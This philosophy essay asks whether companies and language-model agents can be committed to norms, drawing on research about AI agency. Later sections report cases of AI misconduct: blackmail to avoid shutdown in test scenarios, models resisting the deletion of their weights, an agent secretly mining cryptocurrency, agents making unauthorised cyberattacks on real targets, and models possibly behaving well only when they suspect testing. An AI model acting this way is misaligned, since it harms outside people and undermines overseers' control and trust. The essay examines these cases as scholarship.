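List and Pettit define an agent as anything that represents how things are, has states that motivate it, and can act on both. By this definition, a simple robot is an agent. Pauer-Studer objects that the definition describes only the mechanics of agency. A robot does not choose how its program turns its states into movements, but a group has to choose its decision procedure and needs a reason for its choice. For example, voting only on conclusions might be quick and consistent but unsuitable for a court, which owes the parties an explanation.

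List and Pettit do say later in their book that group agents can recognise obligations and answer other people's claims. Pauer-Studer objects that they add these abilities to the mechanical account without showing how the two fit together. In her view, a group's constitution connects the two. By "constitution" she means the group's legal form, structure and aims, which together make it, say, a university rather than a cartel. They give the group an understanding of what it is, and its decisions have to make sense given that understanding.

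Suppose a company claims to respect workers' rights but moves production to countries where it can exploit workers. On Pauer-Studer's account, this company fails to meet its own standard, because its conduct would make sense only for a company that put profit above everything else. She also mentions the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, whose accounting and consulting branches competed harshly with each other after 1989. The firm resembled the woman whose left hand worked against the rest of her, except that both branches knew what they were doing.

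Pauer-Studer is right that a definition broad enough to include simple robots cannot explain commitment. Her further claim that no functional account could explain how a group responds to reasons is less convincing. A board that detects a clash between two decisions, looks up which has priority and reverses the other is responding to reasons, and we can describe each step by what it does. Even if she is right, nothing she adds to the functional account is an experience. A company can have a constitution and act in keeping with it or against it without feeling anything.

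Her account raises a difficulty about how groups begin. A group can't choose its first decision procedure without already having one, so its founders, who are conscious, have to choose it for the group.

### Whether accountability presupposes experience

Someone who is sure that commitment requires experience can turn the test round and conclude that companies have no commitments. *What it might be like to be a group agent* reports an argument of this kind by Baddorf, who reasons that collectives are not conscious, so they have no minds and cannot be accountable. Whether to accept this depends on why accountability should require consciousness. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, offers reasons, and his argument has three premises:

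1. A moral agent is a being that is accountable for what it does.
2. Only a being that can choose its acts freely and knows right from wrong is accountable.
3. Both of these capacities presuppose consciousness.
4. So only conscious beings are moral agents.

The first premise is close to a definition, the second is widely accepted, and the third is disputed. For Himma, choosing freely requires at least being the direct cause of one's behaviour. Someone made uncontrollably angry by a drug doesn't meet this condition, but a board that reverses its own decision seems to. Knowing right from wrong requires moral concepts, a grasp of basic principles, and the ability to recognise which facts make a rule relevant and to apply the rule to clear cases. A good compliance department can meet these requirements for a company, though its staff are conscious.

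Himma also argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. This is true of punishment that is meant to hurt. But a fine can lead a company to change its policy, and an order to pay compensation can make up for the customer's loss, whether or not anything in the company feels shame.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It would give to charity and sometimes betray its friends, but it would never feel sympathy or guilt. Her argument that it could not be a moral agent, which she also applies to algorithms, goes roughly as follows:

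1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and answers to others for what it does.
2. To act for moral reasons, a being must understand what it is to hurt or help someone, and must care about it.
3. Only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand this or care about it.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
5. So they are not moral agents.

The fourth premise is true of zombies by definition, and Véliz thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says it is false of algorithms. The third premise is the crucial one. Suppose a zombie is standing on a woman's foot. She asks it to move because it is hurting her, and it does. Véliz doubts it has responded to her reason, since it has no idea what pain is like.

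Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that people often understand why something is wrong without knowing what it is like for the victim. We can't imagine what an octopus feels, but we understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Véliz can answer that we have at least felt some pain. She accepts that a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because any experience of pain is enough. Semler asks what this small amount of experience contributes. The zombie knows that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. A defender of the third premise has to explain why this knowledge is not enough for moral understanding. Semler concedes that the reply is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

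The other half of the third premise concerns caring. Véliz follows David Hume in holding that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. She points to psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong, but have no moral convictions. Psychopaths feel pain, so she concludes only that experience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is enough. Psychopaths are good evidence that a moral agent must do more than report norms, but weaker evidence that what they lack has to be a feeling, because, as Semler notes, they also have trouble governing themselves rationally.

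Semler thinks that a being without experiences could still have desires, because a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything. Similarly, a zombie could want other people to be well off and act accordingly. Véliz thinks the "values" of a being that feels nothing are only items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. This is the same dispute as that over what Haugeland meant by "giving a damn", and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other.

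Even if Véliz's argument succeeds, its conclusion is about moral agents, and many norms have little to do with pain. A being does not need to have experienced suffering to understand that a customer who returns a kettle within the refund period is entitled to her money. Even if it could not understand cruelty, it might still be committed to a refund policy or to the rules of chess.

Véliz also has a practical worry that blaming algorithms would let the people who build and use them escape responsibility. She observes that nobody wronged by an algorithm would think of asking it for compensation. But people wronged by a company do ask it for compensation, and they can blame its directors too. The danger she describes is real, but it is a reason to keep blaming the people involved, whatever else we blame.

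### Borrowed commitment

The best reply on behalf of Himma and Véliz is that companies are a bad test because they are made up of conscious people. Semler mentions this reply and avoids relying on companies for that reason. If a company's commitment is just the sum of its members' commitments, we can't learn anything from it about beings without experiences.

The example of the three judges shows that a court's commitment is not simply the sum of its judges' commitments, since a court can be bound by a verdict that every judge on it rejects. But the court follows its procedure only because the judges understand it and think they ought to follow it. If they all stopped caring about the procedure, its rules would bind nobody in practice. So companies and courts show that something can be committed without having experiences itself, but not that there could be commitment with no experience anywhere.

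To see what the members' experiences contribute, imagine that the refund company replaces its staff one at a time with systems that do the same work but feel nothing. The systems notice when a decision conflicts with the policy, recognise fair complaints and correct the company's mistakes. Customers still get the same refunds and apologies. Anyone who thinks the company is no longer committed to its policy has to say what it has lost. The obvious answer, that nobody there cares any more, assumes that caring has to be felt, which is the point Véliz and Semler disagree about. The objection therefore weakens the evidence from companies without giving a new reason to think commitment requires experience.

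*Group agency and artificial intelligence* compares companies with AI systems and tentatively defends the view that both might, under certain conditions, be responsible for what they do. The comparison supports the case for machines less than it seems to, because a company can hire people who already understand promises and complaints. A machine with no conscious members has to do for itself whatever those people do for the company.

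Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that being committed is a position within a practice, rather than an ability. Others in the practice can challenge what one does, impose sanctions and withdraw one's entitlements. Companies hold such a position because the law allows them to own property, sign contracts and appear in court. On this view, a machine could lack commitments however capable it was, and giving it experiences would not by itself change that. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put machines in the required position.

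### Acting, being blameworthy and having interests

Acting depends least on experience. Semler points out that believing Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything. Someone who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich still acts on that belief. Himma thinks accountability requires consciousness, but he separates accountability from action, since he holds that dogs act but are not moral agents. A company's lack of feelings is no reason to deny that it acts when it signs a lease or issues a refund.

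Whether blame requires experience depends on what we want from the one we blame. The customer may want an explanation, her money and a change in how the company treats people, all of which the company can provide, but it cannot feel remorse if she wants that too. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, accepts that theories of responsibility centred on emotions, such as P. F. Strawson's, may exclude beings that have none. Semler adds that even if such beings were moral agents, we would sometimes have good reason to prefer a conscious decision-maker, particularly where relationships or certain kinds of responsibility are involved.

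Having interests is most closely connected with experience. For Korsgaard, a final good is good from some creature's point of view, and a company has no point of view apart from those of the people in it. She therefore holds that whatever is good for a group must trace back to what is good for individual creatures. List reaches a similar conclusion about rights. He thinks we should hold an oil company responsible for its spills, but that it should have only those rights that serve individuals. The right to make contracts usually serves them, but he is more doubtful about the right to spend money on political campaigns, which the US Supreme Court extended to companies in *Citizens United* (2010).

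If interests require experience, which some philosophers deny, there could be beings that have duties to others while nobody has duties to them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, suggest that future machines might be like this. The refund company may already be an example. It owes the customer the price of her kettle, but if its owners close it down, they can wrong only people, such as its workers, its creditors and the customers still waiting for their money.

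## Whether language-model agents are committed to anything

A language-model agent has no clerks or directors whose commitments could count as its own. If an agent repairing a faulty program is committed to making the tests pass, or to telling its user honestly whether they do, that commitment has to come from the model and what it learned in training. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, have no commitments.

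### The argument from architecture

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only an agent capable of commitment can be morally responsible.
2. Commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. An agent with both has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither, so they lack this free will.
5. So transformer-based systems are not morally responsible for anything.

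Keshet supports the first premise by pointing out that we blame someone who deliberately deceives another person, but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Searle's notion of intrinsic intentionality distinguishes a person who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard from a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature. The person is mistaken, because her thought means something to her, whereas the thermometer has malfunctioned. An action is self-attributed when the person doing it takes it as her own, so that she can stand by it or repudiate it. Premises 2 and 4 together imply that language models have no commitments, whatever we think about responsibility.

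Premise 4 rests largely on how a language model produces text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. After "The tests", for example, "pass" might get a probability of 0.6 and "fail" 0.3. The pick is random, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, since randomness does not make anyone the author of the result.

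That is right, but it does little to support premise 4. Users can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, without changing whether the model has commitments. And a woman who tosses a coin to decide which of two friends to visit first may still be committed to visiting both.

Keshet also claims that "[s]ampling is not used during training and is applied only at inference." This is true of pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing texts. But developers usually go on to train the model by reinforcement, which involves sampling outputs from the model and assigning them rewards. According to LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, this second stage pushes a model away from predicting human text and towards behaving as a coherent agent.

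Suppose a model writes eight repairs for a faulty program, and two of them pass the tests. If a pass earns 1 point and a failure earns 0, the average is 0.25. One common method gives each successful repair a weight of +0.75 and each failed one −0.25. It then adjusts the model to make the tokens in the successful repairs more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

So Keshet's claim about training is false of models trained in this way, and so are two others. Keshet says that the training objective captures only regularities in how people use language, but whether a program passes its tests is not a fact about language use. Keshet also says that a model learns without generating anything of its own, but these models learn from their own attempts.

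None of this gives the model a commitment. The CoinRun agent also learned from its own actions, and it ran past the coin without holding itself to anything. Keshet could drop the claim about training and rely on the rest of premise 4, that a transformer neither endorses nor disavows what it produces. One of the paper's examples is a model that asserts in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and defends breaking them in another, with no capacity to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too. We learn more about their commitments from how they respond when someone points out the contradiction, and we can test a model the same way.

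### Doing as well as one's limits allow

Fleig-Goldstein had proposed a test of this kind a few months earlier, which amounts to a reply to Keshet. The test uses only behaviour, because Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone will soon be able to identify a model's beliefs by looking inside it. It starts with a goal, such as getting sums right, and the system's constraints, which are facts about the system that make the goal harder to reach, such as a small memory or a misleading message in the text it is working from. A system does as well as its constraints allow if no other strategy open to a system with the same constraints would serve the goal better.

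Meta-reflection is the capacity to keep doing as well as one's limits allow when those limits change. A chess program that looks five moves ahead may use the best rule of thumb for that depth. If it becomes able to look fifty moves ahead and sticks to that rule when it is no longer the best, it lacks meta-reflection. Fleig-Goldstein claims that a system is committed to a goal if and only if it has this capacity for that goal, at least for some range of constraints. One system is more strongly committed than another if every constraint that defeats it also defeats the other, and some constraints defeat only the other.

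The paper applies the test to two of OpenAI's models. GPT-3 answered 6 when asked for 3 + 3, but if the user then wrote "No, it's 7", it might apologise and agree. GPT-4 kept to 6 after the same false correction. Fleig-Goldstein treats the correction as a new constraint and says GPT-4 adapted to it by giving up its usual deference to the user. On this reading, GPT-4 has a limited but genuine commitment to norms of rationality.

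However, keeping to 6 is weak evidence of a change of strategy, since a model with a very strong tendency to answer 6 would do the same. We would also need to see how GPT-4 responds when the user is right. If it accepts true corrections as well as rejecting false ones, it is tracking the correct answer rather than just resisting correction.

The test does better with people who fall short of their commitments. Suppose two vegans starving on an island both eat meat. One thinks this is wrong, and the other thinks veganism allows it for survival. To tell them apart, Fleig-Goldstein suggests changing a constraint, perhaps with a drug that strengthens resolve. The first vegan might then refuse the meat, but the second would still eat it because doing so doesn't violate her standard. This captures Bilgrami's point that a committed person may fail but still be prepared to do better.

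The test wrongly counts addicts as committed to using drugs. If his dealer is arrested, a heroin addict finds another, and if his money runs out, he sells his furniture. He keeps getting heroin as well as his limits allow, even if he loathes the craving and thinks he ought to stop. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that with more resolve the addict would give up the drug. But under the paper's definition, a pursuit that continues through many changes and would end under one is a bounded commitment, so the addict is still committed to using heroin, at least to some degree.

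Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster would be committed to toasting if it fetched its own bread and ordered more when it ran out. Even a stream that flows around obstacles might, on this view, have a very weak commitment to reaching the bottom of the hill. Searle holds that running water only behaves as if it had goals.

The test therefore measures robust goal pursuit. Kenton and colleagues define agency similarly, by whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Commitment probably requires some robustness, since a person who gives up at the first difficulty was hardly committed. But it also involves judging that one has fallen short, and a system could adapt to every obstacle without making that judgment.

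### Goals fixed from outside

Formosa and colleagues argued in 2025 that present AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, which continually adjusts in order to survive. Because an AI system instead optimises an objective that its designers specified in advance, they conclude that its goal-directedness is "more apparent than real".

The bacterium is a poor example for this argument because natural selection set its goal and the bacterium cannot change it. If a goal fixed from outside is never a system's own, the bacterium has no goal of its own either.

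Models also show goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. LawZero, a research organisation that wants to build AI without drives of its own, calls this "implicit agency". It traces the behaviour to pre-training on texts by people who had goals, and to reinforcement, which strengthens what the model picked up from those texts. Researchers at Alibaba, for instance, reported that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had assigned it this goal, although mining might have been a means to a goal that somebody had assigned.

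Formosa and colleagues have a better argument about full autonomy, which requires a being to reflect on its values and revise them. They compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, and add that the systems cannot critically revise the values that training imposed on them. This may well be true, but it does not show that the systems lack commitments, just as the recruit's failure to question his orders does not show that he lacks them.

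Dung replaces the question of whether a system is an agent with five dimensions on which systems can differ. The most basic is goal-directedness. The others are autonomy (operating without outside intervention and relying on learning), efficacy (affecting the world without anyone's help), planning, and acting for reasons. Dung judges that a language model on its own lacks autonomy and efficacy, because it runs only when prompted and produces only text.

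The agent that repairs the program still waits for someone to give it the task, but it then uses tools to run commands, read the error messages and edit files over many steps. These tools therefore give it some autonomy, efficacy and capacity to plan. It is much harder to tell whether the agent can reflect on its reasons as reasons, which is Dung's proposal for the fifth dimension.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that make up agency, including representation, decision-making and learning. On their account, even a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room has enough of these capacities to count as a very limited agent. They agree that people mostly specify the end goals of today's AI agents and leave only the plans and sub-goals to the system. But they attribute this to current designs and think nothing in the idea of agency requires it.

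Chai and Railton regard regulating oneself in light of norms as a further capacity that only more sophisticated agents have, which fits the weaker thesis. They also think the law could hold AI agents accountable much as it does companies, even if the agents lack a unified self and moral emotions. The agents would only need to follow or violate norms and respond to incentives. This kind of accountability requires less than commitment does, since a rat responds to incentives without accepting criticism.

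### Recognising a failure as one's own

These accounts leave open whether language models meet the criteria of commitment. Experiments can help answer that question, but philosophers will interpret the results differently. A defender of the strong thesis will ask whether a model is aware of itself as bound by a norm, because on that thesis nothing it does is an action without such awareness. A defender of the weaker thesis can grant that the model acts and ask whether it ever does anything because it takes a norm to require it. A follower of Dennett will ask only whether attributing a commitment to the model helps predict what it does.

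A model could recognise a failure as its own only if it could represent itself. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes a model that knows that systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but sends none because it does not know that it is such a system. Perry was in the same position before he realised that he was the shopper with the torn sack. Ward found evidence that language models have some knowledge of this kind and some capacity for introspection. For example, models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency, although no training example mentioned it. But Ward knew of no test of whether a model could evaluate its own aims and change them as a result.

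Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested something close to self-attribution in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey put an irrelevant word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model tended to call the word an accident. If Lindsey also inserted the internal representation of that word into the model's earlier processing, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it might invent a reason for it. The model's answer thus depended on whether the word fitted its earlier internal states. The model did not do this reliably, but the result still counts against Keshet's claim that a transformer never endorses or disavows its outputs.

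A defender of the strong thesis will say that this is at most a check for consistency between two states, and that nobody is aware of having meant anything. The invented reasons support that reading, although the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings invented reasons too. A defender of the weaker thesis can accept that the model keeps track of what it was about to say, and add that a word can be intended without any norm requiring it. A follower of Dennett will point out that "it meant to say that" can now be used to predict whether the model will disown the word.

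In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked what a model's "I" refers to. They trained versions of five open-weight models, which anyone can download, to give one of five answers. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to and when it would cease to exist, but contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements. The researchers then described a plan to end one part of the model's deployment, such as deleting its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and asked the model 64 times in each case whether it approved. In another scenario, they told the model about an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was the model itself.

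| What "I" refers to | Rise in refusals to end it (percentage points) | Answers that an identical copy is "me" |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | 45 | 70% |
| The running process | 52 | 0% |
| The model family | 27 | 39% |
| The goal | 8 | 80% |
| The preferences | 24 | 83% |

Before this training, the models accepted an identical copy as themselves less than 1% of the time. After it, they refused less often to end most things other than their supposed self, so training did not make them resist change in general. A version that identified with its weights approved of handing its work to an identical copy 74% of the time, but to an unrelated model only 18% of the time.

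These results matter for commitment because someone has to be answerable for a broken promise. Suppose an agent tells its user on Monday, "I will fix the remaining faults tomorrow," and on Tuesday a new process runs with the same weights. If "I" refers to the weights, a failure on Tuesday breaks Monday's promise, but if it refers to the running process, the process that made the promise no longer exists and the new one promised nothing. A model could therefore represent itself at each moment and still have no settled self to hold to account the next day. Companies avoid this problem because the law determines which company signed a contract.

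A defender of the strong thesis will say that the models only learned a definition and worked out its consequences, and that a self that 1,200 dialogues can replace is too flimsy to be bound by anything. People also get much of their self-conception from others, but theirs is rarely so easy to replace. The results don't threaten the weaker thesis either, because the models protected what they identified with, and self-protection doesn't require thinking about what one ought to do. On Dennett's view, the self-conceptions are real to the extent that they predict which plans a model will refuse. But the models only chose between options in imagined situations, so Hao and Ho measured stated preferences, not what an agent with tools would do.

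### Accepting criticism

Language models readily apologise for mistakes, and sometimes then repeat them. Fleig-Goldstein describes image-generating models that drew an elephant when the user asked for a room with no elephant. When the user complained, the model often apologised and produced a "corrected" picture that still contained an elephant. Newer models handle this request better, but similar failures remain.

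Experiments that Fleig-Goldstein cites suggest that dogs look guilty when they expect a scolding, even if they have done nothing wrong, though many owners think the look shows that the dog knows it has misbehaved. A model's apology may likewise be a response to the user's annoyance and not to the mistake. This must have been true when GPT-3 apologized for saying that 3 + 3 is 6, because it had made no mistake.

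Language-model agents may respond to a sanction by promising to change and then carry on as before. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) therefore proposes measuring what agents do, and checking whether harsher sanctions change their actions or only what they say.

Defenders of either thesis would take an apology followed by another elephant to show that a model can talk like a committed person without being committed. They would disagree about a model that stopped making the mistake. Someone who holds the weaker thesis would ask whether it stopped because it took the criticism to be correct, and could test this by also criticising it unfairly. A defender of the strong thesis would also require evidence that the model recognised the mistake as its own. A follower of Dennett would treat "it will apologise" and "it will do better" as separate predictions, and attribute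 a commitment only if the second came true.

### Holding to a norm at a cost

A norm that governs behaviour only in situations like those in training looks more like a trained reflex than a commitment. Anthropic had earlier found that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of training would prevent this in Anthropic's Claude models.

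According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training a model on examples of good behaviour reduced its rate of blackmail in one test only from 22% to 15%. When the same examples also included the ethical deliberation behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3%. Another set of training texts contained no such tests and instead showed the model advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. Anthropic reports that 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 84 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Training on the test-like scenarios also did not improve the model's results in separate audits.

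The advice texts describe other people's dilemmas. A model that behaves better after training on them may have applied to its own case a standard it had used only for others, as the woman who found the note about Ann's book had to do before she could see that the promise was hers to keep. A less flattering explanation is that the training made the model write more like a thoughtful person in general, which would make blackmail less likely because thoughtful people rarely do it.

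This is the hardest of the findings for the defender of the weaker thesis to explain, because reasons for a norm changed behaviour more than examples of conforming to it. She can reply that reasons in the training texts need not be the model's reasons when it acts. To answer her, researchers would have to show that the model's deliberation produces its choice, perhaps by altering the deliberation and seeing whether the choice changes. The defender of the strong thesis will compare the model with Sellars's child, whose parents trained her to speak correctly before she could hold herself to any rule. A follower of Dennett will say that being able to predict the model's good behaviour in unfamiliar situations justifies attributing a commitment to it.

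A less reassuring case comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes sustained, unauthorised action by some of the agents against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such actions, by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

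In October, AISI published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. When AISI replayed the situation, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

People also do things they know are harmful, so Mythos 5 may have acted from weakness of will. But a weak-willed person's judgement usually influences her to some degree. If Mythos 5 had been holding itself to a norm against harming outsiders, the news that its target was an outsider should have made at least some difference. The model may not have believed the news, though, and the task was unusual. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, without an apparent solution, and that AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

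Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have held to the norm more firmly, or they may have behaved well only to seem committed because they thought someone was watching.

The replays fit the weaker thesis well. Mythos 5 pursued a goal and could state a relevant norm, but the norm seems to have had no influence on what it did. A follower of Dennett would reach a similar verdict, because the goal of completing the task predicts the attacks, while the norm predicts only what the model says when asked about it. The strong thesis has more trouble. Its defender has to say that unless Mythos 5 had self-conscious commitments, it did not act at all, and its campaign against the project merely happened, like a storm. She can still blame the people who ran the test. But the investigators were trying to find out why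 the model pursued the attack, which is a strange question to ask about something that merely happened.

### Answering to others

The fourth criterion concerns relations between agents. Anagnou and Salge propose to look for norms among models without assuming anything about their psychology, just as some researchers do with animals. Their definition provides three tests:

- **Regularity.** The members of the group come to behave alike.
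- **Social maintenance.** They behave alike because they can reward or punish one another. If every animal in a dry area drinks at the only pool, that is not a norm.
- **Several possible outcomes.** Similar groups can settle on different behaviour, as countries did with the side of the road to drive on.

They apply the tests to an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, in which 24 language-model agents met in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten names. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents could see their last five rounds and were told to collect as many points as possible.

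Suppose an agent expects its partner to choose a certain name with probability *p*. If the agent chooses that name too, it can expect

100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50

points. If all ten names are equally likely, each is worth −35. If recent rounds suggest that one name has a probability of 0.6, it is worth +40. An agent that pursues only points will therefore go along with any convention that gets started, without regarding it as binding.

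Each group settled on a shared name, which differed between groups. Anagnou and Salge conclude that this was a norm by their definition. But a follow-up study with two words to choose from found that groups above a certain size always settled on the same word, so those groups fail the third test. The threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words. By this definition, an agent could choose a word for the same reason in a small group and a large one, but be following a norm only in the small one. The definition describes groups, so it can't be used to determine whether any individual is committed to the group's norm.

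The experimenters had also told the agents what to care about. To see what models care about without such instructions, Anagnou and Salge look at a version of Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity. A model read that several other participants had given the same wrong answer to a question, and it often abandoned its correct answer for theirs. The other participants were only text and could not reward or punish it. In another study, five of six models conformed more when they had reason to care what colleagues thought, for example because their vote would not be secret. Anagnou and Salge say such a model has an "emulated stake", meaning it learned from human texts to behave as if other people's approval mattered to it.

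Haugeland would not have counted this as giving a damn. The behavioural definition of a stake is also very broad. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened, and by this standard a thermostat has a stake in the temperature of the room. Anagnou and Salge accept that the stakes are only "as-if", because they aim to find norms first and look for the mechanism behind them later.

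A follower of Dennett would welcome this approach and ask what more there could be to a norm. Defenders of both theses can accept every result, because an agent that avoids penalties conforms to a norm without answering to anyone for breaking it. A defender of the strong thesis would add that only the experimenters acted in the naming game. The weaker thesis would be harder to defend if agents gave one another reasons, and if an agent that had broken a convention changed its behaviour in response to fair complaints but not unfair ones. None of these experiments tested for this.
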